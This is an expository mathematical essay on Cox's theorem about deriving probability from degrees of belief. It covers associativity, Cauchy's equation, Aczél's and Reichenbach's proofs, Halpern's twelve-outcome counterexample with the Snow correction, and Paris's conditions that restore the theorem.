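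One argument for doing so is that min is a natural rule if someone's degrees of belief are only a ranking, because any relabelling that keeps the order also preserves min. Multiplication needs more information than a ranking contains. But Cox's example of a bank statement is an argument against min. Suppose our belief that each entry is correct, given that the earlier ones are, is 0.99. Under min, our belief that the statement balances is then 0.99 whether it has one entry or a thousand, which few people who have checked bank statements would accept.

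In the bank statement example, two weaker conditions can replace the assumption of strict increase. First, combining two equally doubtful steps must give a lower plausibility than either step has alone, so F(x, x) < x for every x strictly between 0 and 1. Second, if V is possible, and V' is possible given V, then "V and V'" is possible, so F(x, y) is above 0 whenever x and y are. For a continuous, associative and non-decreasing F, these two conditions imply strict increase.

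To see why, suppose that raising y to y′ made no difference, so that F(x, y) and F(x, y′) were the same value z, with x above 0. As t goes from 0 to 1, F(y′, t) goes from 0 to y′, so F(y′, t) = y for some t below 1. Then

z = F(x, F(y′, t)) = F(F(x, y′), t) = F(z, t).

This can be repeated, so z is unchanged by any number of further steps with belief t. As the number of steps grows, their combined belief falls towards a limit c with F(c, c) = c, and the first demand allows only c = 0. So z = F(z, 0) = 0, which the second demand forbids. The same proof with the order reversed covers the first argument of F.

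So instead of asking people to accept strict increase, which Van Horn says some resist, one can ask them about bank statements. The second demand is close to plain logic, but it is still needed, because the rule that returns x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, lowers the belief at every repetition and yet makes a conjunction impossible after two steps with belief 1/2.

### Without continuity

Two strictly increasing, associative functions show what continuity contributes. The milder one is

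F(x, y) = xy/2 if x and y are both below 1, with F(x, 1) = F(1, x) = x.

One rule combines x and y into xy/2 when both are below 1, and returns the other value when either is 1. It is associative, because combining three values below 1 gives xyz/4 in either grouping, and a value of 1 drops out. It is discontinuous at certainty, since combining 0.8 with 0.999 gives 0.3996, while combining 0.8 with 1 gives 0.8.

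Halving every value below 1 and leaving 1 alone still turns F into multiplication. The values 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.4 and 0.45, whose product is 0.18, and F(0.8, 0.9) = 0.36 also becomes 0.18. A reasoner with this F therefore obeys the product rule, but the rescaled degrees of belief leave a gap between 1/2 and 1. Raising them to another power moves the lower edge of the gap but never closes it. Ordinary negation, which turns 0.3 into 0.7, doesn't work on such a scale because it sends some values into the gap.

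The other function does more damage. Every x above 0 and up to 1 has exactly one expression of the form

x = 2^(−n) (1 + e^(−r))/2,

where n is a whole number, possibly 0, and r is a number that is at least 0. Values above 1/2 have n = 0, values above 1/4 and up to 1/2 have n = 1, and so on down the scale. Within each of these bands, a larger r means a lower value. To combine two beliefs, add their n's and add their r's, and convert the result back.

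This F is associative because addition is. Certainty has n = 0 and r = 0, so combining it with another belief leaves that belief unchanged. F is also strictly increasing, because raising x either lowers n, which puts the result in a higher band regardless of r, or keeps n the same and lowers r, which raises the result within its band.

A belief of 0.75 has n = 0 and e^(−r) = 1/2. Each further step with belief 0.75 halves e^(−r) and leaves n at 0, so chains of two, three and four steps have beliefs 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125. The beliefs keep falling but stay above 0.5 however long the chain, because 0.5 has n = 1 and a sum of zeros is never 1.

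No rescaling w can turn this F into multiplication. If one did, w(0.75) would be less than 1, so its powers would shrink towards 0. But combining any number of 0.75s with F gives a belief above 0.5, so every power of w(0.75) would have to exceed the positive number w(0.5), which is a contradiction.

F is discontinuous at the point where the proof relied on continuity. Repeatedly combining 0.75 with itself under F gives values that approach 0.5, so if F were continuous, F(0.5, 0.75) would equal 0.5. Instead, F(0.5, 0.75) = 0.375, while F(0.51, 0.75) = 0.505. Lowering one belief from 0.51 to 0.5 therefore lowers the conjunction by 0.13.

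This reasoner has grave doubts, which n counts, and slight doubts, which r measures, and no number of slight doubts amounts to a grave one. An auditor might think this way if any number of possible rounding errors troubled her less than one possible forgery. Anyone who accepts continuity because belief should not jump also gives up the auditor's attitude, perhaps without realising it, because continuity and strict increase together imply that a slight doubt, repeated enough times, outweighs any other doubt short of impossibility. This is the Archimedean condition, which Aleliunas had to assume as an axiom.

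If F is strictly increasing but not necessarily continuous, a strictly increasing rescaling to multiplication exists exactly when, for any two beliefs x and y below certainty with x the higher, there is some n for which n + 1 steps of belief x are still more credible than n steps of belief y. However small the advantage of x over y, it must eventually outweigh the effect of one extra step. With ordinary multiplication, 0.75 and 0.7 meet this condition at n = 5, since 0.75⁶ is about 0.178 and 0.7⁵ about 0.168. Candeal and colleagues state the condition in the language of ordered semigroups and trace it to earlier work by Alimov.

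The function xy/2 passes this test, although it is discontinuous. The function with the two grades of doubt fails it for the beliefs 0.5 and 0.375. Both have n = 1, and 0.375 has an additional slight doubt. Two steps of 0.5 give 0.25, which is below 0.375. Three steps give 0.125, which is below the 0.15625 from two steps of 0.375. For every k, k + 1 steps of 0.5 give less than k steps of 0.375, because they include one more grave doubt.

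This pair of beliefs also shows that a scale with gaps can be Archimedean and still fail the test. Suppose we delete all values strictly between 1/2 and 1. Combining the remaining values never produces a deleted one, and combining any value below 1 with itself enough times now gives a result below any given belief, so the scale is Archimedean. It still cannot be rescaled to multiplication, because 0.5 and 0.375 remain on it and fail the test as before.

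## The negation and addition rules without derivatives

Once a rescaling has turned F into multiplication, the theorem still needs a rule for negation. Cox obtained it by assuming that S is twice differentiable. Paris and Van Horn assumed only that S never increases, so that someone who becomes more certain of a claim does not also become more certain of its negation. From here on, degrees of belief are rescaled so that certainty is 1, impossibility is 0, and belief in a conjunction is a product.

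### Two equations from events

As in Cox's proof, negating a claim twice gives the claim back, so S(S(x)) = x.

The other equation, like Cox's, comes from computing one belief in two ways. Let y be the belief in B and x the belief in "A and B". Belief in "B and not A" is then y S(x/y). It is also the belief in "not both A and B", which is S(x), times the belief in B given "not both". Since "not B" implies "not both", that last factor is S(S(y)/S(x)), and so

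y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

For a fair die, let B be "above one" and A be "even", so y = 5/6 and x = 1/2. The left side is 5/6 · (1 − 3/5) = 1/3, the probability of rolling a three or a five. On the right, S(x) = 1/2 and S(y) = 1/6, which gives the same probability, 1/2 · (1 − 1/3) = 1/3.

Halpern pointed out that this is Cox's own equation in another form, since substituting S(x) for x in Cox's version and cancelling the double negation gives it. He also observed that only Paris, among those who had discussed the theorem, had mentioned the equation, and he found it hard to see this as a natural requirement on all numbers between 0 and 1. Cox imposed it on all of them in 1946. In a 1978 paper he simply required that S(x) = 1 − x, which Halpern found even less compelling.

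The objection is serious when few degrees of belief occur. If the degrees that occur are dense, the equation need not be imposed, because the argument about A and B establishes it for a dense set of pairs. If S is also continuous, the equation holds for all pairs with 0 < x ≤ y < 1.

### Why S cannot jump

The continuity of S can be proved. Van Horn's argument begins with double negation, which implies that two different beliefs cannot have the same negation, because if S(x) = S(x′), applying S again gives x = x′. Since S also never increases, it must be strictly decreasing.

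Double negation also makes every belief x that occurs a value of S, because S(S(x)) = x. Suppose S jumped from 0.6 down to 0.4 as its argument passed some point. Because S decreases, it could take at most one value strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, at the point itself. But a dense set contains infinitely many beliefs in that range, and S has to take each of them as a value. So S has no jumps, and its limits define it at any values that do not occur.

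The argument depends on S being decreasing, because a function can be its own inverse and map [0, 1] onto itself without being continuous. One example sends every rational x to 1 − x and leaves every irrational x unchanged, so it is continuous only at 1/2.

According to Van Horn, Paris could drop even this condition by strengthening density to require that every value occurs, not just values close to every value. In the derivation above, "not B" implies "not both", so the belief in "not B" is the belief in "not both" multiplied by a number no greater than 1, and S(y) is at most S(x). If every pair of values with x below y occurs as the beliefs in some "A and B" and B, then S can never increase. If the pairs that occur are only dense, this comparison misses some pairs, and one has to assume that S does not increase.

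### Why the answer is 1 − x

S falls continuously from 1 to 0, so exactly one value x satisfies S(x) = x. Van Horn chose the power that rescales this value to 1/2, then cited six lemmas in Paris's 1994 book to conclude that S(x) = 1 − x. An argument about fair dice, counting a coin as a two-sided die, leads to the same conclusion.

Let uₙ be the belief in any one face of a fair die with n faces. For a coin, u₂ = 1/2, because heads and tails are negations of each other and equally credible. Throwing a die with n faces and then one with k faces gives nk equally credible results, so uₙₖ = uₙuₖ by the product rule. uₙ falls as n grows. If each face of a larger die were as credible as each face of a die with n faces, we would be certain that one of any n faces of the larger die comes up, although it has other faces.

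These facts are enough to determine u₃. Twelve throws of a three-sided die have 531,441 possible results, more than nineteen coin tosses (524,288) and fewer than twenty (1,048,576). The twelfth power of u₃ therefore lies between 1/2²⁰ and 1/2¹⁹, so u₃ is between 0.315 and 0.334. Longer series of throws narrow the range to the single value 1/3, and the same comparison gives uₙ = 1/n for every n.

Now take a claim that is true on j of the n faces. Given the claim, those j faces are equally credible, so the belief in each is 1/j. Belief in one of these faces, 1/n, is 1/j times the belief in the claim, which must therefore be j/n. The negation is true on the other n − j faces, so

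S(j/n) = 1 − j/n.

S therefore equals 1 − x at every fraction and, because it is decreasing, at every value in between.

The two equations for S support the same argument without any dice. For two values a and b that could be the beliefs in mutually exclusive claims, define their sum as the value t for which

b/t = S(a/t).

In terms of claims, if "A or B" is true and A and B exclude each other, then B is the negation of A. This definition involves only ratios, so doubling or halving a and b doubles or halves t. By the second equation for S, the same t also satisfies

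S(t) = S(a) S(b/S(a)),

which is the belief that neither claim is true. From these two forms one can check that neither the order nor the grouping of the terms affects a sum. Continuity ensures that for each n there is a value uₙ such that n copies of it add up to 1. The rest goes as it did with the dice.

Without the change of power, the argument gives the other solutions, which Cox had found with derivatives. Suppose the belief in heads is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The comparison of throws then gives 1/√n for each face of a die with n faces, and S(x) = √(1 − x²). With a 25-sided die, a claim that is true on nine faces has belief √(9/25) = 0.6, and its negation, true on the other sixteen, has belief √(16/25) = 0.8. These beliefs add up to 1.4, but their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. Here the exponent m is 2, and squaring all beliefs changes 1/√2 to 1/2 and S(x) to 1 − x.

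### Aczél's sum function

Paris and Van Horn still needed a continuous, strictly increasing F. In 1966 Aczél published a theorem that assumes only that F exists. He started from Alfréd Rényi's axioms for conditional probability, which include the addition and product rules, and replaced x + y and xy in them with unknown functions G and F.

Aczél assumed that the sum function G is continuous and strictly increasing in both arguments. He also assumed that all impossible claims share one lowest value, all certain claims share one highest value, and beliefs take every value in between. He let G vary with the evidence, then argued that it must be the same function for all evidence.

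The first step repeats the reasoning about grouping, with "or" in place of "and". For three mutually exclusive claims with beliefs x, y and z, one can join the first two claims first or the last two first, so

G(G(x, y), z) = G(x, G(y, z)).

A version of the theorem used to reduce F to multiplication also applies to G, for pairs (x, y) whose combined belief stays within the scale. It gives a continuous, strictly increasing function h with h(G(x, y)) = h(x) + h(y).

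For example, the reasoner with beliefs 0.6 and 0.8 has G(x, y) = √(x² + y²). If that reasoner holds beliefs 0.3 and 0.4 in two mutually exclusive claims, the belief that one of them is true is 0.5, because h(x) = x² and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 = 0.5².

Since h is unique up to a constant factor, setting the value of certainty to 1 determines it completely, and there is no free exponent like the one Cox fixed by convention. Negation needs no separate treatment because "V or not V" is certain, so the beliefs in V and in not V must add up to 1.

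### Cauchy's equation

It remains to find F on the new scale. Let A and B be mutually exclusive claims, let x and y be the beliefs in them given V, and let z be the belief in V. "V and (A or B)" is the same claim as "(V and A) or (V and B)". Computing the belief in it both ways gives

F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z).

In the die example, with V "above two", A "three" and B "five", x and y are each 1/4 and z is 2/3. Belief in "three or five" is then F(1/2, 2/3) = 1/3, which equals 1/6 + 1/6.

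Keep z fixed and write f(x) for F(x, z). The equation becomes

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y),

which Augustin-Louis Cauchy studied in 1821. For fractions it is easy to solve. The value f(1) is the sum of n copies of f(1/n), so f(1/n) = f(1)/n, and adding j of these gives f(j/n) = (j/n) f(1). Since "V and V" is V, f(1) = F(1, z) = z. Hence F(x, z) = xz whenever x is a fraction.

Cauchy's equation alone does not determine f(x) for irrational x. For rational a and b, let f(a + b√2) = a. This f satisfies the equation, because adding two such numbers adds their a's, and f(1) = 1. But f(√2) = 0, whereas the straight line through the rational points would give √2. This f sends 99 − 70√2, which is about 0.005, to 99, and 577 − 408√2, which is about 0.0009, to 577.

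In 1905 Georg Hamel used the axiom of choice to construct solutions of this kind for all real numbers. Their graphs come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) cites Cauchy's equation as a famous case in which the solutions depend heavily on the domain, since the only solutions on the fractions are straight lines.

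Almost any regularity condition excludes the wild solutions. Three are especially simple:

- Continuity at a single point is enough. By the equation, f(x + t) − f(x) = f(t) for every x, so if f(t) shrinks to 0 with t at one point, it does so at all of them, and f is continuous everywhere.
- Monotonicity is enough, because an f that never decreases has to stay between its values at the fractions on either side of x, and these close in on x f(1).
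- Boundedness on some interval is enough. If f never exceeds M in size for arguments from 0 to d, then for arguments up to d/n it never exceeds M/n, because f(t) = f(nt)/n. So f(t) shrinks to 0 with t, and f is continuous.

Aczél did not need to assume any of these, because F(x, z) is a degree of belief and cannot fall below 0, the value of impossibility. If x is less than y, then f(y) = f(x) + f(y − x), which is at least f(x). So f never decreases, and F(x, z) = xz for every x. With a belief of 0.005 in A given V, the wild function above would give "V and A" a belief of 99z, although that belief cannot exceed z.

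The philosopher Hans Reichenbach published a similar proof in 1949. As Halpern presents it, Reichenbach took beliefs to be numbers from 0 to 1, gave certainty the value 1, and assumed that beliefs in mutually exclusive claims add. He also assumed that F is differentiable, which makes Cauchy's equation easy to solve. The slope of f at x is the limit of (f(x + y) − f(x))/y as y shrinks to 0. By the equation, this is the limit of f(y)/y, which does not depend on x. Since f has constant slope and f(0) = 0, F(x, z) is x times a function of z alone. That function is z because F(1, z) = z, so F(x, z) = xz. Reichenbach remarked that the result also holds without differentiability, with a more complicated proof. Given that beliefs are never negative, the argument from monotonicity is hardly longer than his.

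Aczél's main advance was therefore in the treatment of G. Reichenbach had assumed the addition rule, which is half of what a theorem of this kind should prove, while Aczél derived it up to a rescaling. Both used their equations at all values, but the reasoning about events justifies them only at values that occur together. Halpern and Paris noticed this gap. Aczél later proved similar results under a condition called nonatomicity, which means roughly that any event with nonzero probability can be divided further.

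### Choosing between the two routes

| | Product function F | Negation or sum function | Beliefs that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach, 1949 | exists and is differentiable | G is addition | all values from 0 to 1 (tacitly) |
| Aczél, 1966 | exists | G is continuous and strictly increasing | every value from lowest to highest |
| Van Horn, after Paris | exists, continuous and strictly increasing | S never increases | a dense set, with constrained triples close to every triple |

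Van Horn's condition on the values is the weakest in the table, since it allows a reasoner whose beliefs are all fractions. His proof and Aczél's each need a strong condition on at least one of their two functions. If F only had to be non-decreasing, it could be min, and if G in Aczél's proof only had to be non-decreasing, it could be max, the larger of the two beliefs, which is how possibility theory treats "or".

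If G is strictly increasing, adding an alternative makes a claim more credible unless the alternative is impossible. A raffle example supports this assumption, much as the bank statement example did for F. Suppose a thousand tickets have equal chances of winning. A reasoner who uses max for G finds "one of the first five hundred tickets wins" only as credible as "ticket number one wins". Few people would treat those claims as equally good bets. Someone who doubts strict increase for "and" but finds the raffle convincing can reach the same theorem through G.

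However, assuming that G exists can be stronger than assuming that S exists. The crude reasoner from the first section has an S and an F but no G. This difference disappears if F is strictly increasing, because the formula S(t) = S(a) S(b/S(a)) then defines G in terms of S and multiplication. Conversely, a strictly increasing G always yields an S, since for each x only one value can combine with x to give certainty.

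Neither route will persuade Shafer. His version of the Sirius example has three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. Someone with no evidence gives belief 0 to each of them and to "there are planets", which combines the first two. So G(0, 0) would have to be 0. But "there are planets" and "there are no planets" both have belief 0, and one of them is certainly true, so G(0, 0) would also have to be 1.

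## Halpern's counterexample on twelve outcomes

Cox, Reichenbach and Aczél applied their equations at every value, although reasoning about events justifies them only at values that some events have. Halpern showed in 1999 that this difference matters by constructing a reasoner with twelve outcomes who meets both of Cox's demands, using infinitely differentiable functions, but whose beliefs cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

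Cauchy's equation, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), gives a small example of the same problem. Suppose someone thinks about nothing but one toss of a fair coin, so that the only degrees of belief are 0, 1/2 and 1. At those values the equation says only that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 2f(1/2). The function

f(x) = x + sin(2πx)/10

meets both conditions. It is infinitely differentiable, and it rises all the way from 0 to 1. But f(1/2) is 0.5, while f(1/4) + f(1/4) is 0.7. If the equation held for all numbers between 0 and 1, an increasing f would have to be a straight line. Since it holds only at three values, infinitely many smooth curves satisfy it.

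### What the product rule says about F

As the die example showed, F must be associative at any constrained triple. For a chain of four events U₁, U₂, U₃ and U₄, each containing the next, the triple is

x = Bel(U₄|U₃), y = Bel(U₃|U₂), z = Bel(U₂|U₁).

Both groupings of these three numbers give Bel(U₄|U₁), one by way of U₃ and the other by way of U₂.

The product rule implies nothing about other triples, because it determines F only at what Halpern called constrained pairs, which are two successive beliefs along a chain of three nested events. F can take any value elsewhere.

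The associativity equation uses F at four pairs: (x, y), (y, z), (F(x, y), z) and (x, F(y, z)). If all four pairs come from a single chain of four events, the equation must hold. But they could instead come from four unrelated chains, none of which contains x, y and z in succession. The rule would then determine all four values of F without making the two sides of the equation equal. Halpern's example has four groups of three outcomes, one group for each pair.

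### The weights and the shift

Each outcome has a weight:

| Outcomes | Weights | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | 10⁴ |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | 10⁸ |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | 10¹⁸ |

If belief in V given U were simply V's share of the weight of U, these beliefs would be ordinary probabilities. Halpern made one change. Whenever U contains all of outcomes 10, 11 and 12, a small amount of weight, δ · 10¹⁸, moves from outcome 10 to outcome 11. Their weights become (3 − δ) · 10¹⁸ and (2 + δ) · 10¹⁸. Write f(A) for the total weight of an event A before the shift and f′(A) for its total weight after it. The belief function is

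Bel(V|U) = f′(V and U)/f(U) if U contains 10, 11 and 12,

Bel(V|U) = f(V and U)/f(U) otherwise.

The denominator is f(U) in both cases because the shift does not change the weight of an event that contains both 10 and 11.

For any fixed U, the beliefs are ordinary probabilities. Belief in "not V" is 1 − Bel(V|U), so S(x) = 1 − x, and beliefs in mutually exclusive events add, so G(x, y) = x + y. Only the way beliefs change with new evidence is odd. While outcome 12 is still possible, the beliefs in 10 and 11 are in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ. Learning that 12 did not happen changes the ratio to 3 to 2, although this news has no bearing on the choice between 10 and 11.

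### Two groupings with different results

Halpern chose the weights so that five degrees of belief each occur in two different groups:

| Degree of belief | One place where it occurs | Another place |
|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | 1 given {1, 2} | 10 given {10, 11} |
| 5/11 | {1, 2} given {1, 2, 3} | 4 given {4, 5} |
| 11/19 | {4, 5} given {4, 5, 6} | {7, 8} given {7, 8, 9} |
| 5/19 | 4 given {4, 5, 6} | {10, 11} given {10, 11, 12} |
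| 3/11 | 1 given {1, 2, 3} | 7 given {7, 8} |

The shift changes none of these. Only one entry is conditional on {10, 11, 12}, and it is for {10, 11}, whose total weight stays the same.

Each group of outcomes now determines one value of F:

- Outcomes 1 to 3 give F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11.
- Outcomes 4 to 6 give F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19.
- Outcomes 7 to 9 give F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.
- Outcomes 10 to 12 give F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

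The last value is the belief in outcome 10 given {10, 11, 12}, which is where the shift shows up. With x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, the two groupings give

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19,

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

So no associative F fits this reasoner, even if F need not be continuous or increasing. This is consistent with the argument about nested events, because (3/5, 5/11, 11/19) is not a constrained triple. A belief of 11/19 followed by one of 5/11 occurs only among outcomes 4 to 6, where it leads to the single outcome 4, and no event has belief 3/5 given a single outcome.

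It follows that no rescaling g can turn F into multiplication. If one did, g(3/5) · g(5/11) · g(11/19) would equal g(3/19) if we multiplied the first two factors first, and g((3 − δ)/19) if we multiplied the last two first. The product is the same either way, so g would assign the same value to two different degrees of belief. This argument requires only that g assign different values to different degrees of belief. It holds even if g is not continuous or increasing, or if the rescaled beliefs do not add up to 1.

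### Why a smooth F still exists

Halpern still had to show that the reasoner has a product function, which means that no constrained pair leads to two different values. The pair (3/5, 5/19) is the obvious one to check, because F differs from multiplication there. The belief 5/19 also occurs among outcomes 4 to 6, but there it is the belief in outcome 4 alone. Any belief conditional on a single outcome is 0 or 1, so it cannot be 3/5.

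The large powers of ten prevent accidental coincidences between events that mix the groups. In such an event the heaviest group has nearly all the weight, so every probability computed from the original weights is within 0.002 of one that arises inside a single group. Halpern also made δ small enough that the shift never reverses the order of two unequal probabilities, which keeps F strictly increasing.

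The proof in Halpern's appendix goes through the chains in which the shift makes F differ from multiplication. It lists only those whose middle event separates outcome 10 from outcome 11, so it omits chains whose middle event contains both outcomes and whose last event contains only one, including the chain that gives F(3/5, 5/19). The omission is harmless, since working through the weights shows that any other chain with the same two beliefs as an omitted one starts from an event of the same total weight, undergoes the same shift, and therefore gives the same value of F.

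The rule therefore specifies F at finitely many points, and the values there increase as required. Halpern extended F to all pairs of numbers from 0 to 1. The resulting function is infinitely differentiable and symmetric, with F(x, 0) = 0 and F(x, 1) = x, and is strictly increasing wherever both arguments are above 0. It satisfies every condition that Paris places on F itself, and every condition that Cox's calculus places on F except associativity.

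Requiring smoothness would not rule out Halpern's counterexample, because a smooth increasing function can pass through any finite list of increasing values. Continuity helps only when combined with an assumption like Paris's density condition.

Halpern required only that δ be small enough, but with these weights δ must be tiny, which keeps this reasoner very close to probability. The event {2, 10} given {1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12} has ordinary probability (3 · 10¹⁸ + 2)/(19 · 10¹⁸ + 11), which exceeds 3/19 by about 1.4 · 10⁻²⁰. Outcome 7 given {7, 8, 9} has probability exactly 3/19. δ must be below about 2.6 · 10⁻¹⁹ to preserve their order, so the two groupings above differ by less than 2 · 10⁻²⁰.

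Nobody could detect such a difference in anyone's judgements. The example refutes the theorem's claim that the beliefs can be rescaled to fit probability exactly, but it does not describe a practical alternative to probability. Halpern conjectured that every belief function meeting Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to one that can be rescaled into a probability, though he left open how to define "close".

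### Fine's theorem on comparative probability

Some theories of probability start from comparisons instead of numbers. In his 1973 book *Theories of Probability*, Terrence Fine considered judgements of the form "V given U is at least as probable as V' given U'". He required that any two such claims be comparable and that the comparisons be transitive. He also required, roughly, that more credible steps make a more credible conjunction, and added a technical condition that always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. Fine concluded that some numerical function agrees with the comparisons and has an associative product function.

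Halpern's reasoner is a counterexample to this conclusion. Ranking all conditional claims by the reasoner's degrees of belief gives an order that meets Fine's requirements. Any numerical function that agrees with this order must preserve the five coincidences. It must also give different values to outcome 10 given {10, 11, 12} and outcome 7 given {7, 8, 9}, since one ranks below the other. The two groupings then disagree exactly as before. The computation depends only on which beliefs are equal and which are not, so the same difficulty can arise on a non-numerical scale.

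Fine allowed conditioning only on certain events. The overlap of any two permitted events also had to be permitted, and the impossible event was excluded, so if there are finitely many outcomes, all the permitted events must share at least one. The twelve-outcome example does not meet this restriction, so Halpern sketched a version with a thirteenth outcome of weight 10⁻⁵ that belongs to every permitted event, and he subtracted that weight from outcomes 3, 6, 9 and 12.

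With those weights the coincidences are only approximate. For example, outcome 1 and the new outcome together have 3.00001/5.00001 of the weight of outcomes 1, 2 and the new one, which differs slightly from the corresponding share among outcomes 10 to 12. Subtracting the weight from outcomes 1, 4, 7 and 10 instead makes all five coincidences exact.

### Reichenbach, Aczél and later proofs

Reichenbach's theorem also fails for finite sets of outcomes. Halpern's reasoner meets all of the theorem's assumptions, but F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19 instead of the 3/19 that multiplication would give.

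The gap in the proof is the step from events to the equation F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z). The equation holds for the beliefs in outcomes 10 and 11, because (3 − δ)/19 and (2 + δ)/19 add up to 5/19. If it held for all numbers, F(3/5, 5/19) would be three times F(1/5, 5/19) and F(2/5, 5/19) would be twice F(1/5, 5/19), giving a ratio of 3 to 2. But no event has belief 1/5 given {10, 11}, so the reasoner's beliefs provide no basis for comparing either value with F(1/5, 5/19).

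The example also refutes versions of the theorem that David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Curtis Langlotz published in the 1980s for use in artificial intelligence. These versions assume that F is continuous and strictly increasing and that S is continuous and strictly decreasing. According to Halpern, the example also refutes Aleliunas's 1988 theorem.

Halpern's example does not refute Aczél's 1966 theorem, which assumes that degrees of belief take every value between the lowest and the highest. That is impossible with twelve outcomes. But the example draws attention to Aczél's unjustified assumption that G is associative. The argument from events establishes associativity only for three degrees of belief that can be assigned to mutually exclusive events on the same evidence.

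Halpern pointed out that Aczél's assumption about values has two readings. It could mean that every value occurs for some V and some U, in which case three given values might never occur on the same evidence. Or it could mean that for each U, every value occurs for some V. Halpern thought it plausible that this stronger reading would fill the gap, but he did not prove it. Aczél told him in 1996 that he knew of the problem.

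Similar mistakes had also occurred in psychology. In 1981 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne found one in a model of how people choose between options, and he knew of at least two others.

### What Cox had actually assumed

Halpern first presented the example at a conference in 1996. He claimed that Cox, like Reichenbach and Aczél, had overlooked the need for the associativity equation to hold at all values. Snow replied in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998) that Cox had made the assumption that defeats the counterexample. Immediately after deriving the equation in 1946, Cox wrote that F must satisfy it for arbitrary values of x, y and z. Halpern's reasoner has no associative F and so does not meet Cox's premises.

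The claim nevertheless reappeared in the 1999 journal article. On 1 March, Snow gave the page and column of Cox's statement in a mailing-list message, *Cox's Theorem* (1999). He said he wrote because other scholars had criticised a colleague for relying on a theorem whose correctness seemed to be in dispute. Halpern replied on 21 May, in *Re: Cox's Theorem* (1999), that he was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right. In his follow-up note, he called the error "a glaring inaccuracy".

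Halpern maintained that the correction changed neither his results nor their interpretation. He was right about the mathematics, since the example still shows that smoothness and the two demands are not enough. The example also counts against the many presentations of the theorem that leave the assumption out. Halpern noted that Cox does not state it in his 1978 paper. In his 1961 book, Cox derives the equation from propositions and then treats it as holding for arbitrary values without comment.

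But the correction changes what the example shows about Cox's 1946 argument. The argument has no gap at this point because Cox adds a premise, so the question becomes whether that premise is reasonable. Someone who thinks only about the twelve outcomes has little reason to accept it. Cox, however, wanted principles that hold "over the whole field of probable inference", and the premise is easier to defend if the same F must apply to every subject.

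Snow also complained on the list that later writers had turned Cox's work into a law that everyone must hold a single set of probabilities. He compared learning about Cox from some of his disciples to "studying Aristotle by reading Ayn Rand". Van Horn answered that the theorem should be judged on its merits, whatever Cox had believed. Halpern (1999), in *Re: counterexample to cox*, agreed, although he did not share Van Horn's confidence in Jaynes's version. He added that anyone who relies on such an argument should list its assumptions exactly, and that most of the few who had tried had omitted important ones.

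## Conditions that restore the theorem

Halpern's follow-up note gives several complete lists of assumptions under which the theorem holds. All are based on Paris's 1994 proof, the only correct and rigorous proof he knew of. The lists differ in how they deal with values of F and S that no events determine.

### Paris's density condition

Besides his conditions on F and S, Paris assumed that degrees of belief run from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain, and that constrained triples are dense. The exact form of the density condition is as follows. Choose any three numbers α, β and γ between 0 and 1, and any margin ε above 0. There must be four events U₁, U₂, U₃ and U₄, each containing the next and with U₃ not impossible, such that

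Bel(U₄|U₃) is within ε of α,

Bel(U₃|U₂) is within ε of β,

Bel(U₂|U₁) is within ε of γ.

A finite set of outcomes can never meet this condition, but a simple infinite one can. Suppose a positive whole number n is chosen with probability proportional to 1/n². Each number from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999 has at most four millionths of the total weight of that range. One can therefore pick a subset of the range with any desired share of the weight to within a few millionths, then a subset of that subset, and so on. Starting from larger numbers makes the match as close as one likes.

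Each outcome here is a single number and can't be divided further, so density is weaker than the nonatomicity that Aczél later assumed. It is also weaker than Halpern suggests in his note. He reads the condition as requiring a dense set of beliefs on any fixed evidence, but someone who has learned that the number is 7 has only the beliefs 0 and 1.

Paris himself said the condition was not very appealing. Terenin and Draper complained that it stops the theorem from applying to a pair of fair dice.

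### Equations imposed on all values

Paris's proof uses density only to show that F is associative and that S satisfies the equations S(S(x)) = x and yS(x/y) = S(x)S(S(y)/S(x)). In Theorem 3 of his note, Halpern therefore dropped density and assumed these equations for all values between 0 and 1. The second equation for S contains ordinary products, so it has to apply to the values after F is rescaled into multiplication. This version covers finite sets of outcomes, including dice, and comes closest to what Cox did in 1946.

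The twelve-outcome reasoner satisfies the equations for S. If S(x) = 1 − x, both sides of the longer equation equal y − x. Associativity alone excludes that reasoner, although Halpern doubted that associativity would be enough in general.

Halpern objects to Theorem 3 because the only support for the equations at values that never occur is that one can prove them at some values that do. Another difficulty is that the beliefs of someone who thinks only about a die determine F at a few points, and infinitely many functions pass through those points. Assuming that F is associative therefore means assuming that at least one of these functions is. If a rescaling g turns the beliefs into probabilities, we can define F(x, y) as the value that g sends to g(x)g(y), and S(x) as the value that g sends to 1 − g(x). These functions meet every condition in Theorem 3. So for any single reasoner, the theorem's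 premises are true exactly when its conclusion is. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether the conclusion is true.

Nir Friedman conjectured that the theorem holds for finite sets if, apart from impossible and certain events, no two pairs of event and evidence have the same degree of belief. This condition would exclude Halpern's example, which depends on five coincidences between beliefs. But it would also exclude a fair coin, since heads and tails are equally credible.

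### Adding irrelevant coin tosses

In Theorem 4, Halpern supplied the missing values by adding events. The theorem assumes that one can extend Bel to a larger set of events so that it meets both of Cox's demands and all of Paris's conditions. All the beliefs, including the original ones, then become probabilities after a rescaling. The obvious events to add are the results of irrelevant coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally credible results, so the belief that one of 614 named results occurs is 0.5996. More tosses give beliefs closer to 0.6, or to any other number from 0 to 1, and three separate batches of tosses provide a chain for any three such numbers. Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in 1954, when he derived probability from preferences between actions.

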